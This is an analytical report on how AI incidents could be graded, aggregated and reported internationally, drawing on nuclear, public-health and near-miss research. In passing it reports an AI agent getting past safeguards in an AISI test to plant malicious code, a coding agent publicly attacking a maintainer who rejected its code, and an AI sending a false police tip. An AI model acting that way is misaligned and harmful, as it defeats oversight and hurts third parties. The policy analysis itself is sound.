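AISI's test in August shows how such judgements could change an event's level. AISI had switched off some safeguards, and the project's maintainer, an outsider, stopped the agent's malicious code. Counting the maintainer's vigilance as a safeguard would mean that one safeguard held. Otherwise, the agent had got past nearly everything that might have stopped it, and the event should be rated at a higher level.

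An AI scale also could not copy the nuclear scale's exclusion of malicious acts, because a large part of what people worry about is criminals using AI to attack a hospital or develop a weapon.

#### Comparing different kinds of harm

INES can compare releases of different radioactive materials because it converts each to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. AI incidents have no common unit for comparing a death, a wrongful arrest and a leaked medical record. The lack of one matters if each type of harm is rated separately and the highest rating sets the event's level, because a Level 3 rights violation should then be about as bad as a Level 3 injury.

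A regulator could convert every harm to money, as Wheatley and colleagues did for deaths, but people would dispute the price of a wrongful arrest. Psychological harm is hard to place on existing scales because it can fall between their levels. Separate ratings for injury, loss of rights and financial damage would be more informative. Officials could still publish the highest rating as a headline, provided they said which kind of harm it was for.

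### How to add up events of different severity

A regulator may want to combine a year's incidents into one score. Suppose its reports about the hospital's software include 200 harmless anomalies at Level 1 and one death at Level 4. The score depends on how much more each level counts than the one below.

| Weighting | 200 events at Level 1 | One event at Level 4 | Level 4's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
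| Linear: each event scores its level number | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Each level counts 2.7 times as much, like nuclear damage | 200 | About 20 | 9% |
| Each level counts ten times as much, as INES intends | 200 | 1,000 | 83% |

With linear weights, a regulator that divided its inspectors' time by score would spend 98% of it on the anomalies. These weights also imply that four harmless anomalies are as bad as a death, which few people would accept.

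With tenfold weights, the death counts for five times as much as all the anomalies together, so the regulator would investigate it first. The two would count equally if each level counted a little under six times as much as the one below. The 2.7-fold weights, based on the cost of past nuclear accidents, are lower than that, so a regulator that used them would still investigate the anomalies first.

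The choice of scoring method can also determine whether safety seems to be improving. Suppose the next year brings only 100 anomalies, but two patients die. The linear score falls from 204 to 108, which looks like a large improvement, while the tenfold score rises from 1,200 to 2,100. A company would therefore have a reason to prefer the linear score.

Tenfold weights are better for ranking harm, but they increase the effect of rating mistakes. If a reviewer puts the first year's death at Level 3, perhaps because the patient was already very ill, the tenfold score drops from 1,200 to 300, while the linear score drops only from 204 to 203. If reviewers agree as poorly as they did on the MIT tracker's ten incidents, a company's tenfold score could depend mostly on who rated its worst event.

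Changes in reporting distort linear scores more easily. If the hospital encouraged its staff to report more, and they filed 1,200 anomalies but there was still only one death, the linear score would rise almost sixfold, while the tenfold score would almost double.

The regulator also can't tell from the scores what to fix. All 200 anomalies might come from the fault that killed the patient, so that one repair would fix everything, or they might be spelling mistakes in the software's menus, which could be corrected without preventing any deaths.

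Publishing the number of events at each level would usually be better than publishing a total. "200 at Level 1 and one at Level 4" is short enough for a headline, and readers can decide how much a death should count. If a regulator needs a single score, for instance to decide which hospitals to inspect first, it should choose the weights before it sees the results and publish them alongside the ranking.

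## Whether AI harms are separate events, and what public health does instead

Some harm from AI doesn't come as separate events, so a regulator can't publish the number of events at each level of severity. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). That total is probably too low, because OpenAI gave separate rates for signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and of suicidal planning (0.15%), and 500,000 roughly matches the smaller one. Some chatbot users have reportedly gone into hospital or died, but nobody can say on which day the distress began or which conversation was the incident.

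Fake sexual images raise the same difficulty. Thousands of people, acting separately, used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, including images of children. At the peak they made about 6,700 an hour. The AI Incident Database records this as one incident. If it had added an entry for each image, it would have doubled in size in about 15 minutes.

Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a **standing condition**, meaning continuing harm spread over many people, with no clear start or end and no single event. A standing condition can do more damage than most incidents and still go unreported, because the EU's and California's legal definitions describe single events.

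### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues designed a test for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as health and finance, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the incident in scope, or does an exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
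3. Is it so dangerous that countries should respond before anyone confirms harm? Examples are expert-level help with a biological weapon and the theft of a dangerous model's weights.
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Could it spread across borders?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

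The three possible results are "escalate" (international mobilisation), "alert" (sharing information or offering help) and "discard" (no international action). The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group linked to China used Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
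| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
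| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The targeting case is excluded only if military uses of AI are excluded, and governments disagree about whether they should be. The same exclusion would remove the case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship. In the school shooting, AI might have detected the danger but did not cause it.

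Gomez and colleagues call the ricin plot a near miss. It may well have been a near miss for a poisoning, because the authorities stopped it before anyone attacked. But it may not have been an AI incident at all, since nobody had confirmed that AI played any part and the accused already knew some toxicology. Discarding the case was reasonable on that evidence, provided that somebody looks at it again if investigators later find that a chatbot supplied the recipe.

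The two standing conditions also fit the test awkwardly. Neither the fake images nor the distress among chatbot users reached severity level 4 in any single category of harm, yet both count as escalated. The result apparently depends on treating many smaller harms as one large one. That seems like the right way to measure what happened, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment.

Half of the ten incidents led to escalation, but that share can't be used to estimate how often real incidents would. The researchers chose both the cases and the criteria, and they had no independent answer to check the results against. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and suggest repeating the exercise with a wider group.

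### Four ways to miss a serious harm

The exercise was more useful for finding gaps in existing rules. Gomez and colleagues identify four features that lead regulators to miss serious harm:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** California's clause on stolen weights, for example, requires a report only after someone is hurt.
- **Judging each incident alone.** Harm that builds up from many small events never reaches the threshold. They propose grouping incidents that share a technical cause (such as one faulty model), a behaviour that appears in several models, or a context (such as a common attacker).
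- **Using thresholds that nobody can test quickly.** An engineer can't tell overnight whether a fault infringed EU-law obligations on fundamental rights. Regulators could agree on measurable substitutes beforehand.
- **Applying rules for single events to standing conditions.** No moment arrives at which a reporting deadline starts to run.

Grouping would help with the sixty deaths at (e) in the hospital example, because one software fault caused all of them. But someone has to see all the reports to group them, and developers hold most of the early evidence and have little reason to share it. The researchers give this as an argument for compulsory reporting.

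Even full access to developers' records would sometimes not be enough. The propaganda network left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered it, and one audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time.

### Reporting a change in the rate

For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose reporting when the rate of harm moves outside an agreed range. Regulators and developers would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor each one continuously, and then decide what to report. The trigger could be a sudden spike above the usual level, a sustained rise over a set period, or a rate above a fixed limit set for a particular harm.

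Suppose the agreed baseline is that 0.07% of a chatbot's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the company must report any rate above 0.10%. If the number of users grows by half and the rate stays the same, the company has nothing to report. If an update makes the chatbot more flattering and the rate rises to 0.11%, the company must report the increase, even though nobody can identify a single incident.

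A change in the rate is also better evidence than the rate itself. Some people develop psychosis whether or not they use a chatbot, and people in distress may be especially likely to talk to one. So the 0.07% doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT does. A jump soon after an update would more likely be due to the update, unless the company had also changed how it detects distress.

The proposal has a serious weakness when the usual level of harm is already too high. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado call for defining "acceptable baselines" for ongoing harms, including fake sexual images. If the baseline for Grok were 6,700 images an hour, the company could keep producing them at that rate indefinitely without reporting anything. For images of children, the limit should be fixed and close to zero. A limit based on change from a baseline makes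 more sense for distress, which would exist at some level without AI.

Public databases also contain too few incidents to build a baseline from, and the companies hold the conversation records. Gomez and colleagues warn that without a shared baseline, developers will each set their own differently.

### How countries report outbreaks

Public-health officials have long had to decide when a local problem concerns other countries. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly all the world's governments, require countries to immediately report even a single case of any of four diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO), according to a WHO briefing. The four are smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype.

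For other events, national officials answer four questions, which appear in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require notification within 24 hours after officials finish assessing the event. India, New Zealand and the United States were among the countries proposing that the same article limit the assessment to 48 hours, according to a compilation by WHO (2023).

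Several parts of this system would suit AI. The four listed diseases work like Gomez and colleagues' third criterion, because officials can report a case without first arguing about its severity. They also don't need to establish the cause, or whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. If an event doesn't qualify, the chart's instruction is "Not notified at this stage. Reassess when more information becomes available." That would have suited the ricin plot better than "discard".

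The question about international spread would work less well. Anyone can use an online model from almost anywhere, so the answer would nearly always be yes, and one more "yes" would make the event notifiable. If hospitals in five countries used the faulty dosing software, a single unexpected death would be enough. Notification might be desirable for a dosing fault, but a trivial chatbot error would also qualify if it was strange enough.

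#### An alarm with one setting

After WHO is notified, its director-general, advised by a committee of experts, can declare a **public health emergency of international concern**. The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. For years, this declaration was the only formal level of alarm.

In 2015, the panel that reviewed WHO's handling of Ebola criticised this arrangement. WHO had declared an emergency in August 2014, months after health authorities confirmed the outbreak, and the panel recommended considering an intermediate level that would engage other countries sooner. The same complaint arose again in January 2020, when the committee split over whether Covid-19 was an emergency and WHO waited another week before declaring one.

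WHO's member states amended the regulations in 2024 and added a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an infectious disease must already be an international emergency and meet four further conditions, or for the first three be at high risk of meeting them:

- it spreads widely within several countries
- it exceeds what their health systems can handle
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption
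- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society

The new level is higher than the old one, so it doesn't give the earlier warning the Ebola panel wanted. Gomez and colleagues' "alert" comes closer.

More levels are not always better, though. Humanitarian agencies used to grade their response to disasters in three tiers, but in 2018 they replaced the tiers with a single decision about whether to scale up. A single decision leaves less to argue about, and everyone knows what follows from it. An intermediate level is most useful when there is an easy early action to take, such as warning other developers about a fault.

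An emergency declaration also suits sudden events better than lasting ones. WHO declared polio an international emergency in 2014, and the declaration was still in force more than a decade later. An "AI emergency" over distress among chatbot users could easily last as long, and people would probably stop paying attention to it.

### Did it reach the patient?

Hospitals classify an incident by what happened to one patient. WHO's 2009 classification for patient safety has four classes, which fit the dosing example well.

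| Hospital case | WHO class | Test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unused fault | Reportable circumstance | There was significant potential for harm, but nothing happened |
| (b) Pharmacist catches the order | Near miss | The incident did not reach the patient |
| (c) Patient gets the dose, unharmed | No-harm incident | It reached the patient and did no discernible harm |
| (d) One death | Harmful incident | It reached the patient and did harm |

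All four are "incidents" in WHO's sense, whereas the OECD would call the first three hazards. WHO's classes also avoid the problem that led the OECD's experts to drop near misses. Staff only need to know whether the error reached the patient, which they can usually check in the ward's records. They don't have to judge how close the patient came to harm, or whether a pharmacist counts as a safeguard.

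For an AI agent, the equivalent question could be whether its action reached an outside person or system. Claude's false tip reached the Philadelphia police's system, so it would be a no-harm incident. A blocked attempt to send it would have been a near miss.

The classes are much less useful for distress. Every troubling reply reaches the user, and nobody can tell from one conversation whether the reply did harm. Hospitals have a similar problem with infections caught on the wards. Staff can rarely say which missed hand washing caused an infection, so they track the infection rate as well as individual errors.

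### Phases instead of counts

A disease is **endemic** when it persists in a population at a fairly steady level. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to kinds of AI incident and proposes six phases, each of which might call for a different response.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident, though some may have gone undetected |
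| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have reduced them |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work |

A phase can describe an ongoing condition, which a list of incidents cannot. It would also show the weakness of a tolerance based on changes in the rate of harm, because "endemic, unmitigated" describes a rate that is steady but still too high.

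To find the phase, the researchers adjusted the AI Incident Database's monthly counts for late reports, growth in use and media attention. They then used statistical methods for detecting sudden shifts or hidden states in the data.

#### Self-driving cars

They tried this on 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, from July 2014 to February 2025. California provided an unusually good check because companies that test self-driving cars there must report each collision within ten days and state how many miles their cars have driven.

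The news-based record was nearly useless for this purpose. Abraham and colleagues assigned phases separately from each source, and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is an agreement score of 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance. In more than half of the months compared, the news-based record had no incidents even though companies in California had reported collisions.

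For example, after the company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in California fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because journalists were writing about Cruise.

The database's incidents include Teslas with human drivers and events outside California, so the two records did not cover quite the same cars, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, anyone who used the news-based counts to judge whether self-driving cars were getting safer would have been badly misled.

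Dividing incidents by miles driven helps only a little. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents for 23.4 million miles driven in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The apparent fall in the rate over that period was well within what chance could produce.

#### The severity weights

The researchers also weighted the 75 incidents by severity. They loosely modelled the weights on KABCO, a scale that grades traffic crashes by the injuries they cause.

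| Severity | Weight | Incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The number of incidents showed no clear trend. The weighted score rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance. Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious.

The weights can't support that suggestion, because the ratings measured impact on national security. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and Uber's fatal crash in 2018 were both rated below substantial, while directions from the navigation app Waze during a wildfire were rated substantial. Each crash therefore counted for 3 points at most. At 50 points each, the crashes would raise the total from 180 to at least 274. Both happened early in the period, so the change would probably also erase the upward trend. The researchers acknowledge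 the problem and recommend rating incidents on an established injury scale, such as KABCO itself.

#### Deepfakes

No equivalent of California's mileage reports exists for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on the site GitHub, and media attention from Google searches.

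The adjusted figures jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. This result held when the researchers changed their assumptions. But GitHub bookmarks are a poor measure of how many people make deepfakes, especially once anyone can ask a chatbot such as Grok for one.

The choice of phase was less certain than the jump. The six-phase rules classed the period since 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced deepfakes overall. The change is defensible, but it reverses the message to a government, which might leave a harm alone if it were classed as mitigated.

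Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should declare the phase and use the statistics only as evidence. To demonstrate this, they identified three turning points, including Cruise's arrival and departure, from the database's reports on self-driving cars, without using California's figures. The demonstration is weak because they had already studied those figures and no independent panel took part. A fairer test would ask experts to declare phases before seeing the official data.

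There is demand for such declarations. The AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as a "default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale.

### Would governments warn each other about AI?

In September 2026, the US and China agreed to create a channel for notifying each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical sentences in which the two governments described the agreement. The White House wrote "SI incidents" and China's State Council wrote "AI incidents", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

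The difference in name hardly matters, since both sides mean the same technology. The scope matters more, and US officials have described it in different ways:

- On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a system for incidents that could threaten national security, as reported in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.
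- The White House's statement that month mentioned incidents without any qualification.
- In November, Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

An agent that broke into a Chinese power company's network would qualify under all three. A chatbot that worsened the distress of thousands of Chinese users might be a serious incident but not a threat to national security. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the channel were still unsettled on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That commitment is separate and does not define an incident.

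#### What health reporting has that AI lacks

Governments can all report to WHO, which can also follow up reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them. A direct line between Washington and Beijing has no such third party. If one side stays silent, the other has to find out for itself, and its questions may sound like accusations.

Governments also can't report an incident they don't know about. A hospital that sees a case of smallpox tells its health ministry, but an American AI company might not have to tell anyone in Washington about an event, and California's reports go to a state emergency office. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the main doubts about the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support will produce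 "a channel rather than a process".

Reporting can hurt the country that does it, even when the rules are clear. After South Africa promptly told the world about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that reports an AI incident could expose a weakness in its defences, reveal what its best models can do, or invite restrictions on its companies. The US and China would each have these worries about the other, its main rival.

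Politics can also close a channel when it is most needed. China suspended a hotline with the US in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages about minor events would be one way to build that habit and also show whether both sides understood "incident" in the same way.

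Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Its advantage over the US-China channel is that some of the companies most likely to notice an incident have signed it.

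Rival governments would most plausibly notify each other about a short list of events that endanger both, agreed in advance as the four diseases were. An agent spreading through foreign networks and the theft of a model that can help make biological weapons would be good candidates. Each government would want to hear about these from the other, which gives it a reason to report its own. Neither has much reason to tell the other about distress among its chatbot users, so national regulators will probably remain responsible for standing conditions, though they could still compare rates across countries.

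## Whether wording changes how people judge risk

The US wrote "SI" and China wrote "AI" in their agreement to notify each other about incidents. The difference is unlikely to confuse officials, but a newspaper reader who sees "super intelligence incident" might picture something much more alarming than a wrong drug dose.

Most tests of whether wording changes how people judge risk have been about storms, spacecraft and road crashes. The main experiments about AI vary the description of the technology, not the term used for a failure.

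### A lucky manager and a Mars rover

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to rate the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. The manager made the same poor decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager as highly when the mission survived by luck as when it succeeded, and lower when it failed. Similarly, a hospital manager who installed the dosing software without testing it might win praise even after (c), when a patient took ten times the right dose and was unharmed only by luck.

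In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to operate an imaginary rover on Mars and decide whether to drive through a severe sandstorm. Some participants also read a paragraph, not given to the control group, about earlier drives through storms that had done no damage.

Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported the results in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers. The storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About 75% of those who knew about the earlier lucky drives chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others, which is a large effect for one paragraph of text. Both groups said they knew the risk was 40%, so the first group had not simply misread the odds.

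These experiments use "near miss" more narrowly than most safety fields do. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, limit the term to good outcomes that depended on chance and exclude last-minute rescues. The unharmed patient at (c) fits this definition, but the pharmacist's catch at (b) fits it poorly because a person stopped the error. People may react differently to an event that ended well because someone was paying attention.

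### "Almost happened" and "did not happen"

The same team, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), found in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that people were less likely to buy flood insurance if they knew that a house had escaped earlier storms by luck. In a second study, they asked about evacuation and varied the stated probability of damage, and near-miss information still made people less cautious.

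The 2012 paper tested whether a different description could reverse this. Its three settings were a household deciding whether to evacuate, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, but the effect weakened or disappeared when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley and colleagues found this pattern among people with varying experience with the hazards.

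In *Close encounters*, an article for disaster-preparedness workers, Dillon calls the first kind of event a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. The labels mostly reflect how people look at an event, since the same close call can often fit either. For example, accounts of the false report about a Chinese ship stressed either how close it came to starting a war or that officials caught it in time.

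It is less clear whether a vulnerable description makes people more careful than those who hear nothing. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that it encourages precautions. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting near misses*, reads their research as showing only that it cancels the reassurance a near miss can give. On this reading, people who learn that a disaster almost happened take about as many precautions as people told nothing about a near miss.

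A later experiment supports Sandman's reading. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley presented participants with a hurricane threat and one of three backgrounds: a near miss without damage, a near miss with memorable signs of harm, or no near miss. People given the near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than those in either of the other groups.

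If Sandman is right, a regulator that publishes AI near misses to alarm people may not succeed. A bulletin with the words "no patient was harmed" could leave hospitals less careful than no bulletin at all, and better wording might only make them as careful as they would have been without it. The bulletin would still be useful to an engineer, who needs to know which drug had the wrong dose, whether or not the bulletin is alarming.

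### Why a lucky escape reassures people

Dillon thinks near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels, not how likely people think it is. People remember a harmless storm as mild, and they recall it when the next storm comes. This explanation fits the rover experiment, in which people accepted the 40% figure and drove anyway. It also suggests that publishing the odds of an AI failure may do little to change behaviour if readers remember similar failures that ended well.

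The 2015 experiment suggests that optimism is part of the explanation. People who read about a near miss without damage felt more optimistic in general, and the more optimistic people took fewer precautions. Reading about the near miss did not change people's general willingness to take risks. The evidence for the role of optimism is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the near-miss information but not the optimism. Something else that the information changed could have affected both optimism and precautions.

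Sandman's more charitable explanation is that being reassured can be rational. Safety professionals usually believe they know roughly how often a dangerous act ends in an accident, so they take each additional near miss as a sign that the act is still going on. Most other people don't know that rate, so for them each near miss is evidence that accidents are rare.

A run of harmless errors can be strong evidence that the risk is lower. Suppose a nurse thinks that wrong orders that reach a patient do harm either 10% of the time or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The nurse should then put the chance that the next one does harm at 30%. If five in a row do no harm, the 10% figure becomes about 19 times as likely as the 50% figure, and the chance of harm on the next one falls to about 12%. The nurse isn't being complacent by lowering the estimate, because the evidence supports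 it.

The rover's operators already knew the odds, so they had no such excuse. AI is between these two cases. Nobody knows what share of control incidents would end in serious harm, so a run of harmless ones is some evidence that the share is low. But that evidence goes out of date quickly. If a company replaces an agent with a more capable one, the old agent's failed attempts to plant malicious code are little evidence that the new agent's attempts would fail.

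Sandman advises anyone who wants to use a near miss as a warning to stress luck and play down skill. This would sometimes mislead readers. When the pharmacist catches the order at (b), a safeguard has worked, and an honest account has to include that. It is better to state what stopped the event and which safeguards remained, as aviation investigators do when they grade close calls. Readers can then judge whether luck or good design prevented the harm.

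### Near misses outside the laboratory

Dillon and Tinsley worked on all of these experiments, so the later ones are not independent replications. Evidence from other researchers is more mixed.

Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for people who had evacuated needlessly for Bertha and therefore ignored the warnings about Fran. They found that the Bertha evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about evacuating for Fran. Hurricane Dorian missed Florida in 2019, and residents of flood-prone areas became less worried about flooding afterwards. This looks like the near-miss effect, although most people worry less once a storm has passed.

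*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reports the opposite result from a survey of agricultural students in Ireland. About a quarter of the students (106) had had a close call in the previous year. Between 78% and 91% of these students gave higher ratings of risk, depending on the type of risk, and the link between close calls and perceived risk was statistically significant. But a survey like this can't show that the close calls caused the higher ratings. Students who handle bulls and heavy machinery every day may have more close calls and also know more about the dangers.

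Experiencing a near miss may also affect people differently from reading about someone else's. A student whose sleeve catches in a machine can't easily see the event as a success. Most people will learn about AI near misses only from the news, which is closer to the situation in the hurricane experiments.

### Who gets the blame for a crash

Wording can affect blame as well as caution. Tara Goddard and colleagues tested this in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019). Each of 999 participants read one of three versions of a news story about a driver who killed a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian, as in "a pedestrian was hit", and another focused on the driver. The third also described the crash as part of a wider pattern of road deaths.

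Readers of the version that focused on the driver blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more. Mentioning the wider pattern increased support for making roads safer. This last result is probably the most relevant to AI because it concerns what people want done as well as whom they blame.

Likewise, four different descriptions of the hospital death at (d) could all be true. "A patient died after receiving ten times the right dose" mentions nobody who could be responsible. "A nurse gave a patient ten times the right dose" suggests the nurse was responsible, and "software recommended ten times the right dose" suggests the software's maker was. "The software has recommended the wrong dose at five hospitals" suggests the software should be recalled.

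The results may not apply directly to AI incidents. Most readers have a clear idea of what drivers and pedestrians do, but not of how responsibility is divided between a model's developer, the company that sells a product built on it, and the hospital that installs it. That uncertainty might make readers rely more on the wording. It might also lead them to judge by their general opinion of technology companies, regardless of the story.

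### "AI", "algorithm" or "computer program"

Markus Langer and colleagues tested names for the technology itself in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022). They ran two studies of people without special expertise, with 397 and 622 participants, and varied the term for a system that makes or supports decisions, using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program".

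The term used for a system affected how complex people thought it was and some of their evaluations of it in use, including how much they trusted it. This matters for incident databases that ask the public for reports, because a patient's relative may not think to report "a computer program" to an AI incident database, even though the hospital's software is the same whatever they call it.

Differences in wording also make opinion polls harder to compare. If people give different answers in a survey about trust in "algorithms" and one about trust in "AI", some of the gap could come from the wording.

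### "Hallucination" and other humanlike words

Many common words for AI failures come from psychology. "Hallucination", for example, means perceiving something that isn't there, which a chatbot doesn't do when it invents a court case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such words encourage people to attribute perception, belief or understanding to a system, but acknowledges that the proposed alternatives are also metaphors. "Rogue" has a similar problem because it suggests that an agent has rejected its operator's authority, when it may have processed a form incorrectly.

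Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether humanlike wording changes people's views of AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited US participants online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses, after excluding people who did badly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, then answered more questions.

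Four groups each read about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems, described in either humanlike or plainer language. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

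The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who was responsible when AI did harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether safety testing works. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that wording made no meaningful difference.

| Result for humanlike wording | Both technologies combined | Language models | Recommendation systems |
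|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of little or no effect | 12 outcomes | 7 | 10 |
| Inconclusive | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Weak evidence of an effect | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only possible effect was on the question of whether AI would match human teachers, and with so many comparisons, it could easily be due to chance. But the articles on catastrophic risk made people much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style.

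This is good evidence that a few humanlike verbs don't quickly transform public opinion. It is weaker on the questions most relevant to incidents and to concerns about the word "rogue". For language models, the results were inconclusive on whether the AI itself was responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of it.

The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With 175 people in one language-model group and 162 in the other, a conventional test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Combining the data for the two technologies lowers that threshold to about 0.2, which is conventionally considered a small effect rather than a negligible one.

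The comparison with the articles on catastrophic risk is not quite fair, either. The researchers compared the humanlike and plain groups with each other, but compared the 97 people who read the catastrophic risk articles only with their own earlier answers. Some of these people may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. Even so, their views on who was responsible for harm barely moved, and the result on loss of control, the belief one might expect the articles to change most, was inconclusive.

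None of this research tests an incident label directly. The articles explained how the technology works, and didn't describe the same failure as a "hallucination" to one group and an "error" to another. Langer and colleagues changed the name of the system rather than that of the event. Claims that "rogue", "near miss" or "control incident" makes people more or less worried about AI therefore rest on analogy with hurricanes and road crashes.

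### An order to say "super intelligence"

The US government has made a much larger change of wording than any of these experiments tested. President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" on their websites and in reports, policy documents and other official communications. Agencies don't have to revise older regulations, contracts or grants, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

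The order defines "super intelligence" (SI) as the same technologies that US law already calls AI. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Until the law changes, the term covers both the world's most capable model and the hospital's dosing software, if that software meets the existing definition of AI.

Trump explained the new name by telling the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order, as quoted in DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, says that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence and that the government's language should reflect this. It also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies.

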